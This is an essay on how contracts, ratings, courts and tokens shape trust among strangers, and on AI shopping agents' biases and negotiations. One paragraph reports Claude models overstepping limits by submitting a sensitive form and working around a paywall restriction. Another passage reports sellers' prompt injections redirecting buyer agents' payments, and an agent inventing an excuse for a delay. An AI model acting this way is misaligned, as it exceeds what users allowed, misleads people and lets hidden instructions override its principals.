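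Malhotra and Murnighan told some players that their partner had chosen a binding contract, and all of these players handed over the money for two rounds. When they then heard that the partner had turned the contract down, only about 40 percent handed it over. Among players who never had a contract, about 86 percent handed over the money at the start, and their trust did not fall in the third round. Malhotra and Murnighan concluded that players with a contract had credited the contract rather than the partner for the first two rounds.

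A simpler explanation for at least part of the drop is that the players were reacting to the refusal itself, since a partner who has accepted a contract twice and then refuses one looks as if he is planning something. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about how contracts affect trust in people generally.

Kuwabara's experiments avoid this problem because nobody refused anything. In the first, 101 students played clients hiring agents online. Each client could spend up to 10 points a round. A client who spent 6 points got back 18 if the agent did good work and 3 if the work was bad. The agent earned 6 for good work and 12 for bad.

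Kuwabara randomly assigned the clients to four markets. In the first, nothing protected them. In the second, a contract gave agents a 90% chance of being fined if they did bad work. In the third, clients could see agents' ratings and rate them, and in the fourth they dealt with the same agent throughout. A computer played all the agents and always did good work, so clients got equally good work in every market but could explain it differently. After eight rounds, the clients heard that their market had no more agents. They then played three rounds in a market with new agents and no protection.

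Clients under contract spent nearly all their points from the beginning, while clients with no protection spent between 30 and 40 percent. In the last three rounds, clients who had previously been under contract spent the least, less even than those who had never had protection. Dealing with one agent throughout made no clear difference. Clients who had used ratings spent about 1.6 points more than those who had never had protection.

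These clients trusted less than beginners, spending less than the unprotected clients had in their first three rounds. If contracts had only failed to teach them about strangers, they should have behaved like beginners. Kuwabara's suggestion that they had come to see themselves as less trusting would explain the difference. Contrast would also explain it, since an unprotected market probably looks more dangerous to someone who has just left a safe one.

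Kuwabara tested the contrast explanation by weakening the contract so that it worked only half the time. While the protections were in place, clients trusted agents about equally under contracts and ratings. After the protections were removed, clients who had used ratings still trusted more. One or two days later, participants answered questions about trust in general, such as whether most people are basically honest. On a seven-point scale, people from the ratings market averaged 5.01 and people from the contract market averaged 4.10. The result is unusual because few experiments change what people say about strangers in general. But the study compared only those two groups, so it doesn't show whether ratings had raised trust or contracts had lowered it.

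### Ratings and honesty

In a separate experiment, 83 students played the agent. An agent earned 1 point for each hour of good work and 3 for each hour of bad work, and computer-played clients decided whether to hire him. Honesty fell sharply in all the protected markets when the protection ended after 20 rounds. Agents who had worked under contracts did slightly fewer hours of good work than agents who had never had any enforcement, though chance could explain that gap. Agents who had worked under ratings did more hours of good work than those who had never had enforcement.

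This last result depends on which rounds are compared. When Kuwabara used the unprotected group's first three rounds instead of its last three, the ratings group did not clearly differ from it. Kuwabara cautiously suggests that ratings may not make people more honest, but that people's honesty falls less when they lose ratings than when they lose contracts or a regular partner.

These results came from markets in which partners never cheated and nearly every rating was positive. Bohnet and Huck ran a similar experiment in 2004 with real people on both sides. Kuwabara reports that when they removed the ratings, trust and honesty both fell back to the level of the group that had never had ratings. Their system showed only how a partner had acted in the previous round, and cooperation rarely rose above 50 percent while the system was in place.

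Kuwabara also looked for the effect among real eBay users. He recruited 475 people for a survey through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and dropped 62 whose answers were missing or didn't match their public eBay profiles. Of the rest, some played the sender in a trust game with $5 and others the receiver. Half reported their eBay feedback scores before playing, and half afterwards.

Being an active eBay user made no difference to how people played. People with more positive feedback trusted more and returned more, but only if they had just reported their scores. Points earned as a buyer were associated with more trust, and those earned as a seller with more honesty. This fits Kuwabara's idea that ratings affect how people see themselves. But a long history on eBay had no detectable effect on people who weren't thinking about it, and most people aren't thinking about it when they meet a stranger.

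Experiments based on reminders also have a poor record. Kuwabara cites a study reporting that people filled in an insurance form more truthfully after signing it at the top, but the journal retracted that paper in 2021 because of evidence that someone had fabricated the data. Kuwabara's own data are separate, but relying on the eBay result would be unwise until someone replicates it.

The evidence so far suggests that contracts leave people warier of strangers for at least a few rounds and that ratings do not. There is less evidence that ratings leave people more trusting. Today's marketplaces also combine ratings with escrow and refunds, which Kuwabara considers similar to contracts in effect.

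### Weak, medium and strong enforcement

Real courts catch some cheats and miss others. *More Order with Less Law* (Bohnet, Frey and Huck, 2001) studies how the chance of being caught affects honesty over time. In its game, if the first player stays out of a deal, both players get 50 cents. If she enters and the second player keeps his word, each gets $1.50. If he breaks it and a court holds him liable, she still gets $1.50, and he gets $1.20 after paying the legal costs. If he gets away with it, she gets 20 cents and he gets $2.50.

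| Chance that the court holds a cheat liable | What a cheat earns on average | What the first player earns on average from a known cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $2.37 | $0.33 |
| 50 percent | $1.85 | $0.85 |
| 90 percent | $1.33 | $1.37 |

At 90 percent, cheating earns less than the $1.50 from an honest deal, so everyone is honest and a conscience makes no difference to anyone's income. At 50 percent, cheats earn more than honest people, because cheating pays and the first player gets more from dealing with even a known cheat than the 50 cents she gets by staying out. At 10 percent, cheating pays even more, but only if the first player agrees to deal. If she can recognize a cheat, she stays out, and he gets 50 cents while an honest person gets $1.50.

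Bohnet and colleagues assume habits that earn more money spread. If so, honesty should grow under weak enforcement, die out under medium enforcement (where courts work about half the time), and stay as it is under strong enforcement.

They tested this with 154 students at Berkeley and Harvard, who played nine rounds. Most of them changed partners every round. The first three rounds had weak, medium or strong enforcement, depending on the session, and the last six always had weak enforcement. After each round, the players heard how many people in the room had kept their deals, but learned nothing about their next partner.

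In the first three rounds, players with changing partners kept 86 percent of deals under strong enforcement, 51 percent under weak and 32 percent under medium. The share of deals kept then rose during the rounds with weak enforcement, from 41 percent in the fourth round to 77 percent in the ninth. Of the 69 second players, 33 went from cheating to keeping their word, and none of them went back to cheating.

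The paper's title overstates these results. Weak enforcement made the people who dealt more honest, but in the ninth round 35 of the 69 first players stayed out. Only 26 of the 69 possible deals, or 38 percent, ended honestly, compared with 86 percent under strong enforcement.

The model also does not fully explain why honesty rose. First players could not recognize an honest partner, so an honest second player got no more deals than a cheat. His honesty only improved the figure announced to the room, which helped everyone. Some players may have been keeping that figure up so that others would go on trading. But honesty was highest in the last round, when there was no future trade to protect, so at least some players seem to have changed how they wanted to behave.

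The round-by-round figures also suggest that the damage found in the contract experiments may be real but short-lived, although a single session of 28 people can't settle that. In the session that began with strong enforcement, 12 of 14 pairs dealt honestly in the third round. When enforcement became weak, first players entered only nine deals in the next round, and second players kept two of them, the same collapse that Malhotra and Murnighan saw. By the ninth round, however, second players were keeping eight deals out of ten. Malhotra and Murnighan followed their players for two rounds after the contract ended, and Kuwabara for no more than four, so their experiments may have ended too soon to show a recovery.

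Bohnet and colleagues ran one more session, in which eight pairs stayed together for all nine rounds. Every pair dealt honestly in the eighth round. In the ninth, which both sides knew was the last, no first player entered. Eight rounds with the same partner had given the players plenty of assurance, but apparently no trust that remained once that assurance was gone.

### Tokens in place of favors

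Money is an institution that can substitute for trust, though it is so familiar that people rarely think of it that way. In *Money and Trust among Strangers*, Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2013) had 448 students at Purdue University play a game in which, at each meeting, one player could help the other. Helping left the helper with 2 points instead of 8 and gave the other player 20 instead of 8. Players switched at random between being able to help and needing help, so everyone did best if everyone always helped. In groups larger than two, they met a different anonymous person each time, so a helper had to trust that some other stranger would help him later.

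Half of the sessions also had tokens. They had no value, and nobody had to use them. Players soon began to offer help in exchange for a token and to spend tokens on help. Bigoni, Camera and Casari (2020), in *Cooperation among strangers with and without a monetary system*, give the share of meetings in which the helper helped:

| Group size | Without tokens | With tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.7 percent | 54.0 percent |
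| 4 | 49.1 percent | 54.6 percent |
| 8 | 34.2 percent | 47.9 percent |
| 32 | 28.5 percent | 51.7 percent |

Without tokens, a large group can keep people helping only if members respond to a refusal by refusing others and agree on when to do so. With tokens, someone who refuses to help doesn't get a token, so he has nothing to spend when he needs help. Nobody has to organize a punishment, and two people can use tokens even if the rest of the group does not. In pairs, where each player could already repay or punish the other directly, tokens made things worse.

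The right-hand column makes tokens look more effective than they were, because it leaves out meetings in which the person who needed help had no token. In groups of four, these were 39.5 percent of all meetings. Camera and colleagues report that, across all group sizes, helpers gave help in only 13.9 percent of such meetings, compared with 45.6 percent of meetings in sessions without tokens. If the 13.9 percent rate held in groups of four, helpers there gave help in about 39 percent of all meetings, compared with 49 percent without tokens. In groups of 32, help would probably still be more common with tokens, but by a smaller margin than the table suggests.

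Someone without a token may have refused to help others, or may have been unlucky and needed help several times in a row. Players mostly treated both cases the same way. Free help to strangers was common in the sessions without tokens but nearly disappeared in the sessions with them. Players relied on the next stranger wanting a token, which is closer to assurance than to trust.

The 2013 experiment did not test whether free help would return if the tokens were removed. In a later experiment with groups of eight, Bigoni and colleagues gave 48 students five tokens each, ten times the supply their groups needed. They calculated that players with so many tokens would have too little reason to earn more for trade in tokens to last. In the last of the five games, these players helped in 14.6 percent of meetings, compared with 71.9 percent in groups with the right number of tokens and 47.1 percent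 in groups with none. The failed token system left the students worse off than having no tokens, even though they could have ignored the tokens and helped one another for free, as the groups without tokens did.

### Habits that carry over

The attribution argument predicts that people will learn little about strangers from cooperation that is in everybody's interest. *Habits of Virtue* (Peysakhovich and Rand, 2016) found that such cooperation can still carry over to later games. Participants first played a series of games in which two players could cooperate or cheat. For some, the games usually lasted long enough to make cooperation worthwhile, and for others they ended so quickly that cheating was the better choice. Everyone then played one-time games with anonymous strangers.

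People who had played the long games were more generous to strangers, more willing to punish selfishness, and more likely to say that people can be trusted. The effect appeared only in people who tended to rely on intuition rather than careful reasoning. Cooperation had apparently become a habit for them, and they continued it without considering whether the new situation still rewarded it.

This seems to contradict the finding that dealing with a regular partner produces no lasting trust. But Peysakhovich and Rand's participants cooperated with a succession of people, while Kuwabara's clients and the eight pairs dealt with only one. A habit formed with many partners may extend more easily to the next one. If so, an institution can raise trust even when everyone knows why people are honest, provided it leads them to deal with many strangers and most of those deals go well.

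### What decides the direction

Kuwabara argues that ratings have to work well before they can crowd in trust, which would explain why nothing carried over in Bohnet and Huck's experiment, where partners often cheated. Enforcement can therefore be too weak to build trust, and the results with contracts show that it can also be too strong, because the person protected must still have some reason to care whom she is dealing with.

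Whether a court compensates the victim matters here as much as how often it catches the cheat. In the game that Bohnet and colleagues designed, medium enforcement favors cheats because the court pays the first player in full whenever it holds the second player liable. If the court fined him just as often but paid her nothing, she would get 20 cents from a known cheat whether or not he was caught. She would get 50 cents by staying out, so she would avoid him, and honest people would again do better. By this reasoning, a refund is more likely than a fine to make buyers careless about a seller's character. A fine heavy enough to stop all cheating would also make them careless, and Kuwabara's contracts, which came close to stopping it, paid the client nothing.

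Buyers must also be able to tell honest people from cheats. When Bohnet and colleagues added errors to the first player's judgment of her partner, weak enforcement still favored honesty as long as the errors were small. Above a certain level of error, cheats got enough deals to do better than honest people, and weak enforcement crowded honesty out. Outside the laboratory, the best information about someone's character usually comes from knowing them personally. So weak enforcement may reward honest people while leading buyers to deal with friends instead of strangers.

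Whether honesty extends to strangers also depends on which deals the enforcement covers. The economist Guido Tabellini's *The Scope of Cooperation* (2008) is a model in which parents decide what values to teach their children. Some people feel obliged to be honest with almost anyone, while for others the obligation fades quickly with distance, whether geographic or social. In simplified form, a person deals honestly with someone at a given distance if

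conscience at that distance + expected penalty at that distance ≥ gain from cheating.

Suppose a person gains 7 units by cheating. Someone with a broad conscience would feel 8 units of guilt for cheating a neighbor and 6 for cheating a stranger. Someone with a narrow conscience would feel 5 and 1. Without enforcement, the person with the broad conscience is honest only with neighbors, and the person with the narrow conscience is honest with nobody.

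Now suppose that a village council imposes an expected penalty of 3 for cheating a neighbor. The narrow person becomes honest with neighbors, since 5 + 3 is more than 7. The narrow and broad person now behave identically, because neither is honest with strangers. Teaching a child to have a broad conscience takes effort but no longer changes how the child behaves, so broad honesty dies out. The villagers end up dealing fairly with one another and cheating outsiders.

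Suppose instead that a court imposes the same penalty for cheating a stranger. The broad person becomes honest with strangers, since 6 + 3 is more than 7, while the narrow person still cheats everyone. Parents who value honesty now have a reason to teach it, and as more of them do, strangers become safer to deal with, which makes a broad conscience less of a disadvantage. In this example, the effect depends on the penalty being moderate. If it rose to 6, even the narrow person would be honest with strangers, and parents who wanted honest dealings with strangers could rely on the court instead of teaching honesty.

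## What an AI agent does between two parties to a deal

Courts, ratings and escrow services make strangers safer to deal with, but the buyer still chooses the stranger. An AI agent can make that choice for the buyer. Suppose a woman asks an agent to find her a used commuter bicycle for no more than $300. The agent searches and ranks the listings, haggles with the seller or the seller's own agent, pays, and asks for a refund if the frame turns out to be cracked, and the woman may never learn the seller's name.

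The buyer still relies on the seller, but she now also relies on the company that developed her agent, and perhaps on the company that developed his. If she is unhappy with the bicycle, she often can't tell which of them is to blame.

Shopify now lets AI agents that operate a web browser check out at all its eligible merchants, according to *Shopify Opens Store Checkouts to AI Agents* (2026), an article in the payments trade publication PYMNTS. It is hard to say how many people buy this way, because most published figures come from companies that sell agents, payment services or market research.

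### Telling the agent what to buy

An agent needs to know what its user wants, and some preferences are easier to describe than others. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, compare the two sides of a house sale. The seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale. The buyer cares about the commute, the schools, the layout, the style and dozens of other things, and could not list them all.

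The woman who wants a bicycle might forget to tell her agent that she has to carry it up three flights of stairs. The agent finds a heavy steel one with good reviews, at a fair price, from a seller who described it accurately. Nobody has been dishonest, but she is stuck with a bicycle she can't use. If she had gone to see it herself, she would probably have lifted it and noticed that it was too heavy.

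An agent can also do more than its user wants. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the AI company Anthropic describes cases in which its Claude models submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee, with minimal real-world impact.

### Searching and ranking

Once the agent starts looking, the buyer relies on it to pick well from what the shop or marketplace shows it. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, tested how well AI models do this in a mock online store. Each model saw pages of eight competing products from Amazon, such as staplers or toothpastes, and had to choose a good one for a typical person. The researchers randomly varied positions, prices, ratings and labels to find out which affected the choice.

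The models favored lower prices, higher ratings and more reviews, as a sensible shopper would, but they also favored products in certain positions on the page. If all eight products were identical, a model that ignored position would choose each one 12.5 percent of the time. Allouah and colleagues' estimates imply the following chances for products in different positions.

| Place on the page | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
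|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, first from left | 11 percent | 37 percent | 13 percent |
| Top row, second | 27 percent | 12 percent | 8 percent |
| Top row, third | 23 percent | 12 percent | 20 percent |
| Bottom row, last | 5 percent | 4 percent | 12 percent |

The models still showed the effect when told to ignore position or when given a plain ranked list instead of the web page. They also sometimes overlooked small advantages. When one product had a rating 0.1 higher than seven otherwise identical ones, Claude Sonnet 4 chose a lower-rated one 29 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 15 percent.

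Sellers can exploit habits like these. Allouah and colleagues gave a second AI model one product's description and its competitors' market shares, and asked it to rewrite the description without inventing features. With the product and price unchanged, the new description made no clear difference in three quarters of cases. In the rest the effect could be large, and the largest gain was 24 percentage points of market share, for a phone cover.

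Much stronger models have since replaced the ones in this study, so its exact figures are probably out of date. Even within the study, newer models made fewer simple mistakes than older ones. But an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its preference from the bottom row to the top row, so a buyer can't assume that an agent will keep choosing as it did when last tested.

The agent in the mock store saw only eight products and had nobody to talk to. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), most of them at Microsoft, simulated a larger market with agents on both sides. In one version, agents for 100 customers looked for meals among 300 restaurants. A customer might want certain dishes and a place to park, and the restaurants' agents answered questions and made offers.

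Bansal and colleagues counted a meal as worth twice its usual price to the customer if it met all her requirements, and nothing otherwise. If the dishes usually cost $11 and she paid $10, she gained $12. If she required parking and the restaurant had none, she lost the $10.

When each agent received the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. With an ordinary keyword search, the leading models did worse, but still better than someone who picked the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes without asking about parking, so asking questions on the customer's behalf evidently helped.

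When the agents' search returned 100 results instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few restaurants, no matter how many they could see.

The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it 60 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the market. They hardly ever chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimated that replying first gave sellers a 10- to 30-fold advantage, so a seller in such a market would gain more from replying faster than from offering a better product.

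Some sellers in the simulation also lied, claiming awards they had not won, making up reviews, or warning of food poisoning at other restaurants. Others used prompt injection, hiding commands to the AI in ordinary text, such as an instruction to always select their restaurant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to these commands, while GPT-4o and two smaller models often sent every payment to the seller who had planted one. A buyer who uses an agent therefore depends on it to resist tricks that probably would not work on her.

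### Haggling

Some companies already leave bargaining to software. In 2021, Walmart began using a chatbot from Pactum to negotiate terms with some of its suppliers, whose staff typed their replies. The suppliers have to judge whether the chatbot's offer is good, as they would with a human buyer.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bargained for both the buyers and the sellers of real belongings. Anthropic recruited 69 employees from its San Francisco office and gave each $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. The agents then spent a week posting offers, haggling and closing deals on the company's messaging system without checking with anyone.

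The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met afterwards to hand over the goods. One man's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. When Anthropic asked whether people would pay for such a service, 46 percent said yes.

Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market at the same time, but nobody carried out the deals made in them. In the real version and one of the others, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the remaining two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. When the participants answered a survey about the results, they didn't know which version was real or how the versions differed.

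Sellers represented by Opus got $2.68 more on average for the same item than sellers represented by Haiku, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12, so each gap was about a fifth of that. In one case, the same buyer and seller traded the same broken folding bicycle for $65 when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each. The price estimates come from items that sold, so part of the advantage may reflect Opus finding better partners rather than bargaining better.

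Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but almost all of the gain came from their higher asking prices.

The participants did not seem to notice the gap between the models. On a fairness scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), they rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce.

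With so few people, the survey could have missed a real difference in satisfaction. The participants were also volunteers who worked for the company that makes Claude, and they traded with colleagues. They had a reason to trust each other similar to the one relatives have, since anyone who sold a worthless snowboard would see the buyer again at work. The result is better evidence of whether people can recognize a poor bargain than of whether they would think well of strangers who got the better of them.

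Unnoticed losses matter for trust because gossip, ratings and courts all depend on someone noticing a loss. A seller's agent might get $38 for a bicycle that a better agent would have sold for $65. If the seller thinks the price is fair, he has no reason to warn his friends or change agents, so the developer of the weaker agent keeps him as a customer. Nobody has cheated him, so a rule against fraud would not help.

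His opinion of strangers may stay the same or even improve, because his deals look fair to him. But he may later find out that he has been losing money for years, for example when a friend gets much more for a similar bicycle. In the experiment by Bolton and colleagues, buyers who had been cheated by one seller bought less often from honest ones. People who discover many small losses might react similarly and turn against buyers who merely used a better agent. Anthropic did not test this, because it surveyed participants before they learned which model had represented them.

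### Paying

When the agent pays, the buyer relies on it not to overspend, and on the payment company to refuse charges she did not authorize. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a set of shared technical rules, addresses this with mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the buyer allowed. One kind records her instruction, such as to buy a used bicycle for up to $300, and another records her approval of a particular purchase. Bansal and colleagues report that Google developed the protocol with more than 60 organizations, including Mastercard and PayPal. OpenAI announced its own protocol in September 2025, along with a way to buy products inside ChatGPT.

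Walmart planned to add its own limits on agents in November 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026), Walmart's Agent Profiles will let a customer cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, or approve every order, and the agent never sees her card details. Home Depot will admit agents that identify themselves and the customer they act for.

These measures protect the buyer from an agent that spends too much and the shop from an agent that no buyer authorized. They don't help the buyer judge what she is buying. An agent with a $200 cap can still pay $200 for a bicycle worth $120. A signed mandate could even weaken her position if she disputes the purchase, since it proves that she authorized it.

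There is no single standard yet for how AI agents handle transactions. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that several will coexist, each handling a different part of the transaction. Meta, Shopify, Stripe, Walmart and others are developing an open standard for how personal agents deal with businesses, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026).

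### When the purchase goes wrong

If the bicycle arrives with a cracked frame, the seller may have hidden the crack, or he may have told his agent about it and the agent left it out of the listing. His agent may also have mentioned the crack, and the buyer's agent treated it as a minor fault. Agents can also make things up. In Project Deal, one agent explained a delay by saying that it had been busy moving into a new place.

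The buyer now relies on whoever judges the dispute, usually the marketplace or the payment company. Agents can make the judge's job easier because they bargain in writing, which leaves a record that a phone call would not. But if the buyer's agent ordered the wrong thing and the record shows that the seller delivered exactly what it ordered, he owes her nothing. She would have to complain to the agent's developer, and whether developers are liable for such mistakes is still disputed.

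She also has to decide what to infer about the seller from the cracked frame. Suppose she thought he was equally likely to be honest or a cheat. Suppose also that purchases from honest sellers disappoint one time in ten, and purchases from cheats nine times in ten. If she had dealt with him directly, a cracked frame should raise the chance he is a cheat from 50 to 90 percent.

If the agents also spoil 30 percent of the deals that would otherwise have gone well, honest sellers will disappoint her 37 percent of the time and cheats 93 percent of the time. The cracked frame should then raise the chance that the seller is a cheat to only 72 percent. If she forgets that agents make mistakes, she will still put it at 90 percent, and over many purchases she will come to think worse of strangers than they deserve. If she instead blames every disappointment on the agents, she will learn nothing when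 a seller does cheat her.

### The case for cheaper search and bargaining

Many economists expect agents to make buyers better off despite these problems. In 1937 Ronald Coase argued that the costs of using a market, such as finding out prices and negotiating terms, explain much of how people organize business. Shahidi and colleagues argue that AI agents can do most of this work at very little cost. An agent can ask for many quotes at once and bargain for months without getting tired, so someone who buys a house once a decade could bargain like an experienced buyer. People will also attempt deals that would not have been worth their time without an agent.

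Suppose sellers of similar bicycles ask anything from $200 to $300, with every price in between equally likely. Each quote takes the buyer half an hour, which she values at $10. The lower of two quotes averages $233, and a third would save her only another $8 on average, so she stops at two. The bicycle costs her an average of $253, including her time. If her cousin offers her one for $240 before she starts looking, she buys from him.

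If each quote costs 10 cents to get, the agent should collect 31. The lowest will average $203, so the buyer pays about $206 in all. She buys from a stranger instead of her cousin because the offer is better, as in Yamagishi's emancipation theory. But her opinion of strangers need not change, because the agent did the searching and an escrow service can hold the money.

The saving depends on the agent comparing the quotes. The agents in the Microsoft simulation usually accepted the first offer that arrived. If hers does the same, and quick sellers are no cheaper than slow ones, she pays $250 on average no matter how many sellers it asks, and she would have done better to buy from her cousin.

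Shahidi and colleagues also expect agents to weaken firms that profit from customers' mistakes, such as phone companies whose customers choose contracts that don't suit how much they call. But firms can respond by making prices harder to compare. The internet mostly did not make prices for the same goods converge, though many economists expected it to. Requests that take little effort to send can also overwhelm the people who receive them, as has happened to employers who now get far more job applications. For these reasons Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether agents will make people better off overall.

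### Whose interests the agent serves

Easier search helps the buyer only if the agent searches for her benefit. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that people bring with them to any shop from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its customers as a bowling alley lends shoes. A platform's agent has better information about the platform's products and takes no effort to set up, but it may steer the customer toward what the platform wants to sell or leave out what other shops offer.

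Even a buyer's own agent may not be loyal to her, because hardly anyone will build one themselves. Its developer might offer it free and earn money from advertising or from commissions paid by sellers. In a merchant survey that PYMNTS published, 80 percent of merchants expected to pay a fee or commission on sales made through agents.

Suppose an AI agent is choosing between two bicycles, each worth $300 to the buyer. One costs $250. The other costs $280, and its seller pays the agent's developer a 5 percent commission. If the agent recommends the second, the developer earns $14 and the buyer pays $30 more than she had to. She gets a $300 bicycle for $280, so she is satisfied and uses the agent again. As MIT IDE's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* points out, buyers can't see whether the agent found the best offer or had a reason to promote "sponsored" products. A human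 broker who takes commissions has the same conflict of interest, but a developer can build it into millions of purchases at once.

The experiments by Allouah and colleagues suggest that platforms can also steer agents they do not control. Labeling a product "Sponsored" lowered the chance that a model would choose it from 10 percent to between 8 and 9 percent. The platform's own "Overall Pick" label raised that chance from 10 percent to 20 percent with GPT-4.1, 24 percent with Claude Sonnet 4 and 43 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. With that label, a seller could have raised his price by between 65 and 138 percent without losing sales. A marketplace could therefore favor a product much more effectively by endorsing it than by advertising it.

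A loyal agent also needs access to shops. Shahidi and colleagues, one of whom works for Amazon, warn that platforms may block outside agents or give them worse service to push customers toward their own. Home Depot requires agents to identify themselves, which lets it recognize a customer's agent and turn away impostors. A shop with other motives could use the same rule to recognize the agents that compare its prices most carefully.

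Users could punish disloyal agents by leaving them. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to look for reliable information on how well agents perform, and to ask their friends. But friends can only warn about losses they have noticed, and in Project Deal even people who saw the results from both models showed no clear preference for the better one. Finding out whether an agent steers its users requires something closer to the method of Allouah and colleagues, who gave several agents the same choice many times, changed one thing at a time, and compared what they bought.

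## How people behave when a stranger is represented by an AI

A man selling a used bicycle may be less considerate to a buyer whose AI agent writes to him than to one who writes to him herself. If he has an agent too, he may let it describe the bicycle less honestly than he would. After a few such deals, buyer and seller may both think differently about strangers. Researchers have studied these effects separately, mostly in simple games played for small sums, and know much more about how people behave during such dealings than about what they think of strangers afterwards.

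### Less consideration, and sometimes less trust

People tend to cooperate less with a machine than with a person in the same situation, which researchers call the machine penalty. In many experiments the machine doesn't represent anyone, so a player who takes advantage of it harms no one. But when an AI agent buys a bicycle for someone, it spends that person's money, so a seller who takes advantage of the agent harms the buyer.

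Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, tested how people behave when an AI makes decisions for a real person. They had 2,905 people play five games in pairs, with ChatGPT making some of the decisions for one player in each pair. That player received whatever ChatGPT's decisions earned. The other player said what he would do if his partner decided for herself, and what he would do if ChatGPT decided for her.

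In the trust game, each player started with 5 units. The first could send 2 of them, which became 6, and the second could return any part of the 6. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players got 5 if both cooperated and 3 if both cheated. If only one cheated, the cheater got 8 and the other got 1.

| What players did | Other person decides | ChatGPT decides for that person |
|---|---|---|
| Sent money in the trust game | 74 percent | 62 percent |
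| Average amount returned in the trust game | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 56 percent | 49 percent |
| Cooperated in the stag hunt | 76 percent | 70 percent |
| Average offer when splitting 10 units | 4.81 | 4.53 |

These small differences cut the profit of the person behind the agent by more than a third. Someone who sent 2 units herself and got 2.55 back made a profit of 0.55. When ChatGPT sent the 2 units on someone's behalf, that person's profit was 0.35, even though a real person received the money in both cases.

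Players might treat a stranger worse when ChatGPT plays for her because they doubt it will cooperate, or because they care less about someone they aren't dealing with directly. The stag hunt helps to separate these reasons. A player gets 8 if both cooperate but only 5 if he alone cheats, so the main reason not to cooperate is doubt about the other side. Fewer people cooperated with ChatGPT, so doubt explains at least part of the worse treatment. That doubt was mistaken in the stag hunt, where ChatGPT always cooperated, but justified in the trust game, where it often kept most of what people sent.

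Players also said afterwards that they cared less about an equal outcome when an AI decided for the other person. They rated their concern at 2.99 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 3.26 when the person decided for herself.

Across many studies, people clearly showed less concern for machines than for humans, but the evidence that they trusted machines less was weaker. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) pooled 146 studies that compared a human partner with a machine that performed equally well. An earlier version, *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), lists the average differences. People were less generous and helpful to machines by 0.65 standard deviations, which means the average person dealing with a human was kinder than about 74 percent of people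 dealing with a machine. The gap was 0.38 for moral concern, such as feeling guilty. For trust, it was only 0.02 when researchers measured what people did and 0.11 when they asked people how they felt, and chance could explain both trust figures.

*AI in Debt Collection* (Goetze, Clajus and Stricker, 2026) found a similar pattern when the AI spoke for a company. In the study, 3,514 Europeans read the script of a phone call about an unpaid bill, with either a human or an AI calling. The two groups were about equally likely to trust the information. Those who read the AI version were slightly less likely to call the process fair (87 percent compared with 90) or to say they would do the company a favor in return, such as writing a review (69 percent compared with 72). This is weak evidence because the debt was hypothetical and two of the three researchers work for a debt-collection company.

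On the same scale, Dvorak and colleagues found a drop in trust of about 0.26 standard deviations, well above the pooled average. Several things may explain the difference. Zhou and colleagues stopped searching for studies in February 2024, so they included few language models, and they compared machines with people without looking at people represented by machines. Dvorak and colleagues asked each player for both decisions, which may have encouraged players to treat the two cases differently. Their players also dealt with a version of ChatGPT from January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, and never learned how it had behaved. It's well established that people are less considerate toward machines, and this seems to extend to the people whom machines represent. Whether people also trust machines less depends on the situation.

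### Why it can pay to hide an AI

Dvorak and colleagues also ran a version in which players did not know whether they were dealing with a person or with ChatGPT. They knew the other person could have let ChatGPT decide, and most expected others to do so. Players were still as trusting and cooperative as if they knew they were dealing with a human.

This creates a conflict between cooperation and honesty about the use of AI. ChatGPT always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. When partners knew it was representing someone, they cooperated 49 percent of the time, so the person it represented would earn 2.96 units on average. If she hid the AI and her partner cooperated 56 percent of the time, she would earn 3.24 units, or 9 percent more, with no penalty unless somebody found out.

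Hardly anyone in this experiment would have found out that ChatGPT had made a decision. The researchers showed pairs of decisions to 647 other people and paid them for picking out the one made by ChatGPT. In four of the five games they did no better than guessing. They did better when they could also read the reasons given for each decision, because ChatGPT's reasons were more technical than people's. Today's models write much more naturally, so that clue has probably become weaker.

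Players seem to have seen the advantage of secrecy. They handed over 41 percent of their decisions to ChatGPT when the other player would not know, and 38 percent when he would. That gap is small, and most people who used ChatGPT would have used it openly. But the penalty then falls only on people who are honest about using AI.

Personalizing the AI did not remove the penalty. Some players answered seven questions about themselves, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency, and ChatGPT took their answers into account. Other players treated them no better as a result. They thought the personalized ChatGPT was closer to the person it represented but still an inadequate substitute.

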